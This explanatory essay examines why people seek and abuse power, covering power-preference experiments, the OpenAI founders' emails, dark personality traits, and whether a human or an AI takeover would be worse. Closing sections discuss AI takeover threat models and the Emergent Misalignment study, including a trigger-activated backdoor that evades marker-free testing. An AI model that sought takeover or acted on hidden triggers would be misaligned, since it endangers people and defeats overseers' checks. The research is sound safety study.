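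In Gidseg's *The Allures of Power* (2025), people could spend up to $2 on power over a partner's earnings. The more they spent, the further they could raise or lower those earnings. They often bought more power than they used. Many paid as much to change their partner's "points", which were worth nothing, as to change the partner's earnings. It made no difference whether the partner would learn what they had done, so they were not buying recognition. Over eleven rounds, 37 per cent raised the partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once, 28 per cent only raised them, and 10 per cent only lowered them. The remaining 24 per cent bought power once or not at all.

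Gidseg found hardly anyone who disliked having power, which counts against the idea that a common dislike of it protects us. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) found more such people in a larger experiment, reported in *Who wants Power?*. They recruited 1,800 people in six countries and asked them to divide money between two strangers. One option gave both strangers the same amount, and the other gave one of them more. The experimenters adjusted the unequal option until the participant didn't mind which division the strangers got. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between those two divisions rather than let somebody else choose.

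This worked for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4 per cent would pay to pick, 39.8 per cent would pay nothing, and 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid picking. People who like this sort of power therefore outnumber those who dislike it by more than two to one. They also feel more strongly about it, since they would give up 8.2 per cent of their money on average to have it, while those who dislike it would give up only 4.7 per cent to avoid it. A mistake at the first step could inflate these figures, because someone who actually preferred one division would have a reason to pay other than liking power. But when Gomez-Martinez and Herz kept only the 1,005 people whose first-step choices were perfectly consistent, the average payment fell only slightly, from 50 points to 44.

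All these sums are small. In the six countries, people who wanted power paid the equivalent of about 14 pence for it on average. The power was also harmless, and the experimenters offered it openly, so nobody had to lie or risk prison. The experiments therefore don't contradict Thorstad, who was thinking of world domination. Someone could enjoy setting a stranger's bonus and still be appalled by the thought of abolishing parliament. But the results do count against the simpler view that ordinary people want power only for what it brings them.

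A taste for control would also make trying to seize it more attractive. In the earlier example, where control was worth 100 and the peaceful alternative 60, an agent needed a 67 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If the pleasure of ruling added a tenth to the value of control, the required chance would fall to 60 per cent. This assumes that the taste grows in proportion to the stakes, which nobody has tested.

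### The founders of OpenAI and the fear of a rival

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google already owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. That December, Altman, Musk and several other founders announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. Altman's message is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public through a lawsuit between the two men and through OpenAI's own posts.

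By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars and a company that could raise the money, so they had to agree on who would control it. According to OpenAI's account, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the role of chief executive. On 20 September, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent him and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that he was afraid Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they shared this fear. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI at least as capable as people in every area.) They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

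Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI. They worried that, even if he meant it at the time, he would decide to keep control when the company came close to building it. Their example was the chief executive's job, which he said he hated but needed so that everyone would know he was in charge. They also couldn't understand why the same title mattered so much to Altman, because the reasons he gave kept changing. Musk replied within ten minutes that the discussions were over. He left the following February, and Altman eventually became chief executive, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts.

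OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish, and did so while Musk was suing it, but one of them makes him look better than the company's summary of events does. On 13 September, he wrote that his initial control would "change quickly" as new members joined the board, and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence. He added that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, "we should probably lose". This does not read like the email of a man set on dictatorship. But he would have had to give up the control himself, and Sutskever and Brockman doubted that he would.

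Everyone in this correspondence appeals to the danger that somebody else will rule the world, and nobody argues that one person ought to. That fear can motivate even people who do not want power. Suppose a woman values control at 50 and a peaceful life at 60. She would not seize power even if she were certain to succeed. Now suppose her preferences stay the same, but she comes to believe that if she waits, there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will take control, which would be worth nothing to her. Waiting is then worth only 6. If the distasteful steps needed to seize power reduce the value of success by 10, to 40, she should make the attempt if she has more than a 15 per cent chance of succeeding.

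Her decision in this example depends almost entirely on her belief about the rival, and people often have poor evidence for such beliefs. Musk wrote in 2016 that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That is dangerous advice for people deciding whether to seize power before somebody else does, though it may be good advice for a company trying to win customers. Each side's preparations confirm what the other feared, as they do with Hobbes's neighbours.

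This fear can also create more rivals. OpenAI began partly as a response to Google. According to an earlier statement by OpenAI, Musk said when he left that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. In 2023 he started xAI, which competes with both Google and OpenAI. Several developers of similar strength can keep one another in check, but each now has more rivals to fear than Google had in 2015.

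Brockman saw some of this at the time. In January 2018, he wrote to Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. This argument weakens the motive by making victory worth less. It works best on people who think the race itself could be fatal, and hardly at all on those who fear only that a rival will win.

### The belief that one would rule well

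It is easier to act on fear of a rival if you think you would do better. OpenAI's founders assumed throughout their emails that they would. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that with enough money they had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI would be born. Musk wanted board members with "strong & sensible morals" because the board might end up deciding the fate of the world. None of this is sinister, and people who cared less about doing good might not have considered the board members' morals at all.

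Good intentions can make control more attractive, and they don't limit how much of it a person wants. Someone who wants power to live in comfort will have enough fairly soon, while someone who wants to end poverty and disease everywhere can always use more. He may also find it easier than a selfish person would to excuse a lie or a broken rule, because he can weigh it against the millions of lives he hopes to save. According to OpenAI, Musk said in one call that he didn't care about the shares for himself and only needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

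People may also be wrong about why they want control. In Gidseg's experiment, some players used their power only to raise their partners' earnings. Yet they spent just as much on power over worthless points, which they couldn't use to help anyone. If asked, some of them might sincerely have said that they paid in order to be generous. Their partners did benefit, but a player who wants control even when it does no good may be slow to give it up.

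### Plato's reluctant rulers

If wanting power is a bad sign, perhaps power should go to people who don't want it. Plato makes this argument twice in the *Republic*. In the first book (347), Socrates says that good people won't govern for money or honour. They agree to govern only to avoid a penalty, and the worst penalty is being governed by someone worse than themselves. He thinks that in a city of good people, the citizens would compete to avoid office as fiercely as people now compete to win it.

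He returns to the point in the seventh book (520–521), where philosophers who have escaped from a cave of shadows into the sunlight must go back down to govern the people still inside. They would much rather stay outside. Socrates thinks this reluctance qualifies them to rule, because a city is governed best, and with the least civil strife, when its rulers are those least eager to rule. People who take office to get what they lack will fight over it, and the fighting ruins them and the city. So he wants rulers who have a better life available to them than ruling. Carlsmith would describe such people as having a great deal of satisfaction and very little ambition.

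The experiments give Plato some support. On average, the people in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's study who would pay for power thought better of army rule and of strong leaders who ignore parliament than the others did, and less of democracy. The more people valued power, the less weight they put on equality when they divided money between strangers. In Gidseg's study, about a third of the people who hardly ever bought power bought it in just one round. They made the largest changes of anyone, always in the partner's favour, and Gidseg suggests they may be the best people to put in charge. But they were only about 8 per cent of the sample, and a single purchase doesn't tell us how they would use power they held every day. Someone who pays only when she sees a chance to do a lot of good will look generous on that one occasion.

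Plato's own account of why good people rule also raises a problem for his proposal. He says they rule because somebody worse will if they refuse. Altman gave the same reason for building AI before Google did, and it can persuade anyone who has a low opinion of his rivals. A philosopher who takes office to keep out a tyrant will also find it hard to leave, even if he dislikes ruling, unless he trusts his successor.

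Anyone can also claim to be reluctant. Once people believe that the best rulers don't want to rule, anyone who does want to has a reason to say the opposite, and may even believe it. Musk said he hated being a chief executive, which may well have been true, but he still insisted on the job. To find out whether a candidate is reluctant, somebody would have to watch what she gives up to get power or to avoid it. In Plato's city, the founders pick the philosophers, train them for decades and then compel them to govern. But those founders have great power themselves, and Plato can imagine that they are wise. No such founders exist to choose who runs an AI company or commands an automated army.

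Much of what makes ruling unattractive is the work and the danger. A dictator has to read reports, settle quarrels and keep generals happy. AI systems, which Plato had no reason to consider, could take over the reports and quarrels and replace the generals. People who had turned down power because it would have taken up too much of their time might accept it if it took an hour a week. Moral objections would be harder to remove. Thorstad says that normal humans find world domination unappealing, so it matters whether they object to the burdens of ruling or think it would be wrong. Nobody seems to have asked people which it is.

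### Ten people with the same opportunity

A dislike of ruling others, even a very common one, protects people only if everyone who could seize power shares it. Suppose ten people could seize power, among them presidents, generals and heads of AI companies, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of trying. The chance that none of them tries is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. If two more groups of ten followed with the same odds, the chance that at least one of the thirty would try is about 79 per cent. To keep the chance for the first ten down to 5 per cent, each person's chance would have to be about one in two hundred.

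An attempt may fail. If one in four attempts succeeded, the chance that at least one of the first ten people took control would be about 12 per cent. The other nine also have an interest in stopping anyone who tries.

Those ten people are not a random sample either, because people who want power tend to seek it and others tend to drop out of the competition. Suppose only 2 per cent of the population love power, but each of them is twenty times as likely as anyone else to reach a position from which they could seize it. They would then hold about 29 per cent of those positions, and a group of ten people in such positions would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The factor of twenty is invented, and someone who loves power may not be willing to stage a coup. But the example shows why a reassuring survey of the public could still be poor evidence about the people in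 those positions.

The strength of this selection in practice is an empirical question, and the best evidence on who enters politics is more encouraging. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) covers every municipal politician and member of parliament in Sweden. For the men, it uses the intelligence and leadership tests that the army gave conscripts at about age 18. These politicians scored well above the average of the people they represented. They also scored above their own brothers, so family background does not explain the difference. Politicians came from rich and poor homes in nearly the same proportions as everyone else.

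These results count against the cynical view that politics attracts people who would fail elsewhere. They don't show whether Swedish politicians want power more than their brothers do, because the army didn't test for that. Ability can also be dangerous, since a capable leader who wanted to seize the state would be better at it. The more useful lesson may be that other people choose these politicians. Swedish parties draw up lists of candidates and voters decide between them, so either can turn down someone who wants office. A founder who keeps a majority of the votes in his own company doesn't need anyone else's approval to stay in charge.

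The calculation for ten people assumes that they decide independently. If they don't, 40 per cent could be too high or too low. If all ten belonged to the same party and obeyed the same leader, they might all try or all refrain, and the chance of an attempt would be closer to 5 per cent than to 40. But if each is afraid of the others, a rumour that one of them is preparing an attempt could push several into action, and the chance could be higher.

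The assumption of independence is even less safe for AI systems. Ten copies of one model have the same training and very probably the same dispositions. If there were a 5 per cent chance that this training had produced a system that would try to take control, deploying ten copies would not raise the chance to 40 per cent, as it would if the copies were independent. But if the training had gone wrong, all ten might act, leaving none to stop the others. Ten models from different developers would be more like ten different people, though developers that copy one another's methods may also copy the mistakes in them.

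### Whether power changes its holder

Selection concerns what people are like before they gain power, but the historian Lord Acton was interested in what happens to them afterwards. In 1887, he wrote to Mandell Creighton, whose new history of the papacy he thought was too gentle with the popes, that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". Acton believed that historians should presume wrongdoing by people in power, and presume it more strongly the more power they have.

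If he was right, even a ruler chosen for being decent and reluctant might not stay that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky offered an explanation in a 2008 essay, *Why Does Power Corrupt?* He imagines a tribe in which chiefs take more wives and give their own children more meat. Men who did this would have left more descendants, so natural selection would favour a tendency to exploit power. But nobody becomes chief by announcing such a plan, and people are not perfect liars, so selection would also favour young men who sincerely believe that the old chiefs are corrupt and that they themselves would govern for the good of all. Once they had replaced the old chiefs, they would start to behave like them.

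Yudkowsky admits that people may call this a just-so story, and it would be hard to test. If it is true, people have less reason to trust their own belief that they would rule well, because a future tyrant would feel just as sincere as someone who would rule well. Sutskever and Brockman made a similar point, without appealing to evolution, when they told Musk that his present intentions did not settle what he would do later. The evolutionary explanation doesn't apply directly to AI systems, which had no ancestors who gained by deceiving themselves about power. But a language model could still learn the pattern from human writing, which describes many revolutionaries who became despots.

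Psychologists have tried to observe this change in the laboratory by assigning power at random, so that any difference between people with and without power can't come from who wanted it. In an early experiment, David Kipnis (1972) asked business students to manage fictitious workers who were supposedly in another room. He let some of the managers raise pay, cut pay and dismiss people, while the others could only persuade. The managers with more power tried to influence their workers more often, thought less of the workers' performance, and were less interested in meeting them. The experiment involved few students and only a single afternoon of role-play.

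Much of the later research did not give anybody power. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) had people write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then draw the letter E on their own foreheads. A third of those who remembered having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12 per cent of those who remembered being under someone's power. The experimenters concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. But when the Many Labs 3 project repeated an experiment from the same paper with 20 groups of students and an online group, the effect did not appear. Only three of the ten findings the project tested clearly replicated. These results do not show that power leaves people unchanged, because remembering power may be a poor substitute for having it.

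Experiments with real money are a better guide. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) put people in charge of groups and let them decide everyone's pay, including their own. Leaders could choose options that earned them more but left the group as a whole with less. Among 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more ways of taking money. In a second experiment, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not keep them from behaving worse as the game went on. These results fit Acton's view fairly well, although part of the effect may arise only because a leader with more followers has more to gain from the same dishonest act.

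Power may also have opposite effects on different people. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. On this view, power frees people to act on what they already care about. Choosing rulers by their character would then help, but people would have to judge that character before the candidates had power, when there was little to reveal it.

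Unlike laboratory experiments, studies of politicians examine real power, but politicians don't gain it at random. Close elections come near to random assignment because luck can decide who wins. Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2014) compared the declared wealth of winners and runners-up in Indian elections and found that the winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points faster per year, mainly because of politicians who became ministers. The losers had wanted the same seats, so the gap is hard to explain by saying that the winners wanted power more. Holding office made the winners richer, but it may have done so by giving ordinary people an opportunity rather than by changing their characters.

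A study of Brazilian mayors shows how much the opportunity matters. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used reports from government auditors, who visited towns chosen by lottery. Mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so second-term mayors could not stand at the next election. First-term and second-term mayors held the same office and controlled the same sort of budget, but those who could stand for re-election stole or misused 27 per cent less money.

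## Whether malevolent motives matter

The Brazilian mayors who could stand for re-election stole less than those who could not, probably because they had more to lose. Most of those who stole presumably wanted the money and had nothing against the people they took it from, but money would not satisfy a ruler who wanted his people to suffer.

Malevolence is a disposition to harm others, or to disregard harm to them, beyond what one's other goals require. It includes callousness, as when an official who wants a dam floods a valley without considering the villagers, and cruelty, which might lead an official to flood the valley even if nobody needed a dam.

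### Four dark traits

Psychologists usually study malevolence through four traits called the dark tetrad. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) briefly describes each. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and an excessive need for admiration. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others to get what they want, and care little about morality. Psychopaths are bold and impulsive, and lack empathy and guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's pain.

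People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists believe in a general "dark factor", much as others believe in general intelligence. The traits also come in degrees. For example, many people enjoy seeing a politician they dislike fall into a pond, which is a very mild form of sadism. Althaus and Baumann use the word "malevolent" only for people who score very high on at least one trait.

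Milder forms of malevolence are common. In a survey of more than 37,000 people by Morten Moshagen and colleagues, nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Some of them were probably joking, and others may have had one particular enemy in mind.

That survey, like most research on dark traits, asked people to describe themselves. This can work when the answers are anonymous and nothing depends on them. But someone who fills in the same questionnaire to become a minister has a strong reason to lie, and a Machiavellian candidate will lie better than an honest one, so the test is most likely to miss the people it is supposed to find.

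Research on prisoners has a related weakness, because it covers only people who got caught. A standard checklist for psychopathy has one group of items about cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another about impulsiveness, sudden anger and unrealistic goals. People with the second group of traits often ruin their own plans. Althaus and Baumann worry more about people who have only the first group, and who may never come to the attention of psychiatrists or courts.

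Asking former colleagues should work better than asking the candidate, but he may have charmed, bribed or frightened them. Brain scans might be harder to fake, though they would need much more research and would judge people by their brains instead of their conduct.

### The case for keeping such people out of power

Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often rise to power and have done enormous harm with it, and that advanced technology could let them do lasting harm. They conclude that keeping such people out of power would be good on almost any moral view.

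Their evidence for the first claim is mainly a list of dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and turned on one old comrade after another. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and Albert Speer, his armaments minister, claimed that Hitler watched the film of the hangings over and over. Althaus and Baumann suggest that people with dark traits often crave power, and that these traits may help them get it, especially in a revolution, where anyone unwilling to betray or murder a rival is at a disadvantage. But we can't tell from this list how many cruel people tried to become dictators and failed, or how many dictators were not especially cruel.

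Hindsight can bias the evidence for the second claim, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Historians and journalists look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who killed millions than in other leaders. The killing may also have had other causes, such as civil war or an extreme ideology. Althaus and Baumann reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. This comparison is suggestive, but both men governed a more settled country than Stalin did.

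The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) found a cleaner way to test whether individual leaders matter. They studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with how the country is doing. Economic growth changed after these deaths in autocracies, but they detected no change in democracies. So it seems to matter who the autocrat is, but the study measured growth and doesn't show that a leader's cruelty causes atrocities.

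The third claim concerns the future. Stalin died in 1953, and within a month his successors had ordered the release of about a million prisoners. Althaus and Baumann imagine a ruler like him who has an obedient AI and can copy his mind onto a computer, so that he never has to die. A malevolent person running an AI project might also ignore warning signs or make threats that escalate into war. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence on these broader effects fairly weak. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders make wars and tyranny more likely, and they admit that the long-term effects of even Hitler and Stalin are very hard to assess.

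### Psychopaths in management

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined the results of 92 earlier samples to see whether people with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to become leaders. It found a weak positive relationship, and also that such people were slightly less effective once in charge. It concludes that concern about psychopaths in leading positions may be overblown.

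The average combines different results for men and women. Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with the same tendencies got worse ratings as leaders. In an article for SPSP, a society of personality psychologists, Landay and Harms write that employees strongly disliked bosses with these tendencies, but that a moderate level might help a leader, perhaps because boldness makes hard decisions easier. The researchers still warn that people with these traits can reach management at a dramatic rate in organisations that don't screen for them, according to Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018).

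*Narcissism and Leadership*, another analysis of many earlier studies, similarly found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but no better at leading. Their extraversion explained why they rose, which suggests that people promote them for being outgoing and confident and overlook their other traits.

These findings are evidence against the idea that psychopaths run most large companies, but weaker evidence about who might seize a country. The typical leader in this research is a manager with mild traits in an ordinary workplace, where a human resources department restrains him and murdering a rival would bring no advantage. Successful liars could also make the measured relationship weaker than the true one.

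### The personalities of autocrats

Political leaders are closer to the people who matter here, but few of them will take a personality test. For *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) instead had more than 1,800 election scholars rate the personality traits of 157 candidates from 81 elections on a scale from 0 to 4. Nai and Toros then compared 14 successful politicians whom observers commonly call autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump, with the other 143.

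| Trait | Autocrats | Others | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 1.2 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 1.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 0.9 |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around their average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 1.2 standard deviations would put the average autocrat above about 88 per cent of the other candidates for psychopathy. Nai and Toros report smaller gaps of 0.67, 0.58 and 0.51, but they used a shortcut formula suited to groups of equal size, and they were comparing 14 autocrats with 143 other candidates. The figures in the table allow for the unequal sizes. Some of the gap reflects ideology, since all 14 autocrats are on the right. When they are compared only with other right-wing candidates, the gap in psychopathy falls to about 0.75.

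The ratings are much less certain than the decimals suggest. About six experts judged each candidate, using only two questions per trait. They knew the candidates' political records, and an expert who has read for years that a president jails journalists may well rate him as callous for that reason. The ratings would then show only that autocratic behaviour looks psychopathic, which was already known. The study also compares politicians with one another, so it can't show that they have darker personalities than the public. High narcissism doesn't make someone an autocrat, since the experts gave Emmanuel Macron more than 3.5 for it.

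### When one in a hundred becomes one in six

The earlier calculation about people who love power also applies to malevolence. Suppose 1 per cent of people have severe dark traits, and each of them is 20 times as likely as anyone else to gain power. A population of 10,000 then has 100 people with the traits and 9,900 without. If one in a thousand of those without the traits gains power, that is about ten people. The rate for those with the traits is 20 in a thousand, so two of them gain power, making up two of the twelve people in power, or about 17 per cent.

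As before, the factor of 20 is made up, and the result depends almost entirely on it. The table shows the results for other factors. Its last column gives the chance that a group of ten powerful people includes at least one with severe traits.

| Times as likely to gain power | Share of the powerful | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 17% | 84% |
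| 100 | 50% | over 99% |

The research on managers suggests that the upper rows are more realistic for ordinary careers. Suppose the correlation between a dark trait and whatever gets people promoted were 0.1, which psychologists would usually call weak, and both followed bell curves. The top 1 per cent on the trait would then be two to three times as likely as the average person to reach a position that only one in ten thousand people holds. For them to be 20 times as likely, the correlation would have to be about 0.4. It might be that high in a civil war or a violent party struggle, but nobody has measured it.

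The 1 per cent figure is uncertain too. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of the general adult population and estimated the rate of psychopathy at about 4.5 per cent overall, but 1.2 per cent in studies that used the checklist developed for prisoners. Both figures depend on the cutoff researchers choose, because psychopathy is a continuous trait.

The degree of selection also affects how useful a screening test could be. A hypothetical test that nobody could fake would catch 90 per cent of people with severe traits and wrongly flag 5 per cent of everyone else. If a government gave it to the whole public, only about 15 per cent of those flagged would have severe traits, because the 99 per cent of people without them would produce so many false alarms. Among people who had already gained power in the example with a factor of 20, the figure would be 78 per cent. Althaus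 and Baumann compare such a test to a security clearance, which people accept for a few jobs but which would be far too intrusive for most. They also warn that a government could use the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

### What cruelty adds to indifference

A ruler doesn't have to be cruel to do terrible harm. Suppose an agent judges an act by what it gains from the act, *g*, and by the change in other people's welfare, *h*, multiplied by a weight *w*:

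$$U=g+w\,h$$

The weight an agent gives to others' welfare is positive if it cares about them, zero if it is indifferent, and negative if it wants them to suffer. Suppose an act would gain the agent 5 points but take 1,000 from everyone else. An indifferent agent would do it, because it gives the 1,000 no weight. An agent with a weight of just 0.01 would refuse, because it would value the act at 5 minus 10, or -5. An indifferent AI could therefore be fatal to everyone without hating anyone. For example, it might cover the world's farmland with solar panels, and the people who depended on the crops would starve.

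Next, suppose an act would make the agent lose 5 points and everyone else still lose 1,000. The indifferent agent has no reason to do it. But an agent with a weight of −0.01 would, because it would count other people's losses as a gain of 10. Many acts of repression benefit a ruler at first but later become a burden. A new ruler gains by locking up his opponents, but once he is secure, guarding them is just an expense. An indifferent ruler might then let them go to save money, while a cruel one would keep paying. If machines did the guarding, it would be cheap enough that even a slightly cruel ruler would continue.

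Cruelty can also make a person harder to deter. In the earlier example, where control was worth 100 and the peaceful alternative 60, an agent needed a 67 per cent chance of success. Someone who didn't mind the distasteful steps would need only 60 per cent. If a failed attempt would still damage his enemies, and he valued that damage at 20, he would need only 50 per cent. He can still want to stay alive and out of prison, so punishment has some effect on him. But Althaus and Baumann cite research linking dark traits, especially psychopathy, to extreme risk-taking, and people who like risk may try to take control even when their chance of success is below these thresholds.

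A spiteful person is harder to bargain with. Imagine two rivals who could share 100 units of resources, or fight a war that would leave the first with 40 and the second with nothing. If the first cares only about his own share, he will accept any peace that gives him more than 40. Suppose instead that he also counts each unit his rival has as a loss of 0.3 units to himself. An equal split is then worth only 35 to him, so he will fight unless he gets at least about 54. A deal is still possible, but his rival has to know how spiteful he is and offer enough. If she assumes he is merely selfish and offers him 50, he will fight.

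Malevolence also makes threats more believable. Someone who threatens to torture hostages but would gain nothing from torturing them may back down when the other side refuses to pay. A sadist's threat is more believable because he wouldn't mind carrying it out. He may therefore make more threats, and some will fail, leaving him free to commit the torture he wanted to commit anyway.

Malevolent motives make the largest difference to how much people could suffer. An agent that wants people to suffer has to keep them alive, whereas one that wants their land may kill them but gains nothing from their pain. Althaus and Baumann fear that a sadist with advanced technology could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, with nobody left to restrain him. Some people would consider this worse than extinction. Others would say that extinction is permanent, whereas people who are alive might eventually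 escape or outlive their tormentor. They would have much less hope of this under an immortal ruler.

### Killing without personal malice

Some of the people who have killed most readily believed they were saving humanity. In 1791, Maximilien Robespierre asked the French National Assembly to abolish the death penalty. Three years later he was defending the Terror as swift justice. Revolutionary courts had about 17,000 people executed during the Terror. Robespierre lived modestly as a carpenter's lodger, and his admirers called him "the Incorruptible". Historians disagree about his character, but we don't need to assume he was a sadist to explain what he did, because he believed the republic would perish unless its enemies were killed.

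A fanatic can give other people's welfare a positive weight in the formula above and still kill, because he thinks the deaths will prevent a greater evil or bring about endless good. In principle he should stop when his enemies are gone, but an ideology that explains every failure as sabotage will keep producing new ones. He may also be harder to deter than a cruel man who loves his own comfort, because he may see his own death as martyrdom. And he can't easily compromise with people he considers evil.

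Some doctrines come even closer to cruelty by holding that the wicked deserve to suffer. A believer might take no pleasure in anyone's pain and still think it his duty to inflict it, even after his power was secure. His prisoners would be no better off than a sadist's, and screening leaders for sadism would not identify him.

Althaus and Baumann accept that fanatical ideologies have probably affected history much more than individual personalities have, and might be more dangerous in the long run. They concentrate on personality partly because they expect additional effort against such ideologies or for political stability to achieve less, since tens of millions of people already work on these problems. This argument is about where to spend money and time, and doesn't show that personality is the more important cause.

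Althaus and Baumann add that dark traits and extreme ideas are connected. People with dark traits are more likely to support political violence, and a leader can make the doctrine he inherits more brutal, as Stalin and Mao did. They think dark traits more plausibly draw people to extreme ideas than result from them, since beliefs seem to change more easily than personalities, but the correlations they cite can't settle this. Whether a leader is cruel or sincerely fanatical may hardly matter to the victims, but it matters for policy, because keeping sadists out of politics would not keep out a sincere fanatic like Robespierre.

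### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

If cruelty matters this much, the most dangerous ruler might be a human. Davidson (2025) leans towards this view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He observes that natural selection often favoured selfishness or cruelty in our ancestors, and that people still get away with a lot because nobody can read their thoughts. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI system constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. He thought the AI systems of January 2025 already lived up to human moral standards better than people do.

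Davidson needs to compare a person who has seized power with an AI that has, because seizing power is evidence about what they are like. He thinks that people's values vary less than the possible values of future AI systems, about which we know very little. If so, AI systems that seize power could have worse values than people who do, even if the typical AI has better values than the typical person. Suppose we score values, where higher is better, so that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only agents with a score below −1 would seize power, the people who would do so average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8, because the wider spread leaves room for much worse values.

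Davidson then qualifies this, arguing that an agent's decision to seize power may depend less on how good its long-term goals are than on whether it respects law, property and other people's freedom. An AI could take over because it sincerely wants everyone to flourish. Its takeover would prove that its developers had failed to make it accept human control, but would be much weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals. If the two failures were completely unrelated, the averages in the example would stay at 0 and 1, and the AI would be the better ruler after all.

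Davidson thinks the evidence points to nastier motives in a human than in an AI. A person who seizes the world for himself and a few friends is probably self-obsessed, with dark traits, and may want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI with strange goals might waste the future on something worthless, but it would hold no grudges. Like Hadshar, Davidson allows that a human ruler of this kind might treat others better once he was secure.

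He also points out a weakness in his case. Developers increasingly train AI systems on long tasks such as programming and reward them automatically for finishing. This could produce systems that care about efficiency and progress but only a little about kindness. He still expects such systems to keep some decent goals, since developers would also train them to be helpful, harmless and honest.

Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed several of these steps in comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that trained systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, and that an AI that took over would be much more likely than a human to wipe everyone out, because hardly any competent person wants that. Another replied that we can't know, since no human has ever had that much power. Even Hitler needed people to work and fight for him,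 and he might have killed almost everyone if he could have replaced them with machines.

The first reader replied that most of what people want, beyond food and safety, involves other people. A tyrant might want to be loved or feared, but he would want that from humans, and as long as some survive, things could get better. The reader's opponent thought that AI companions might satisfy a tyrant just as well. This seems hard to settle in advance, but the survivors' chance of recovery is an advantage of human rule over extinction, and it shrinks if the ruler can live forever.

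Davidson expects developers to notice and correct selfish behaviour during training, but one reader doubted that they could detect it in a system much cleverer than themselves. Another reader thought the argument holds if it is fairly easy to give AI systems good values, but not if it is hard. In the numerical example, the question is whether the average AI really scores 1. If it scores −1, the AI is worse both before and after the takeover.

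The replies weaken Davidson's tentative claim that a human takeover would be worse on average, but they do less to weaken his point about the worst cases. An AI that kills everyone for a meaningless goal is a complete disaster, but a vengeful person with the same power might do something his victims would find worse than death.

### Can an AI be malevolent?

Davidson assumes in the comparison that AI systems are unlikely to be sadistic, because nobody sets out to reward them for it. Althaus and Baumann were less sure, and suggested that systems which learn by competing with one another might develop something like malevolence if it helped them win, much as it may have helped some of our ancestors. A system could act this way without feeling anything, because malevolence in the formula requires only a negative weight on other people's welfare.

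In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a different route in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples did not discuss violence, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, admiration for leading Nazis, and dangerous advice to a bored user about taking pills. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, about 6 per cent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned.

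They trained other copies of the model to find the cause. A copy trained on secure code behaved normally. So did a copy trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change, so it mattered that the assistant was putting an unsuspecting user at risk. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain marker. That copy gave misaligned answers to about half of the main questions when the marker was present and almost none when it was absent, so a test without the marker could have missed the problem.

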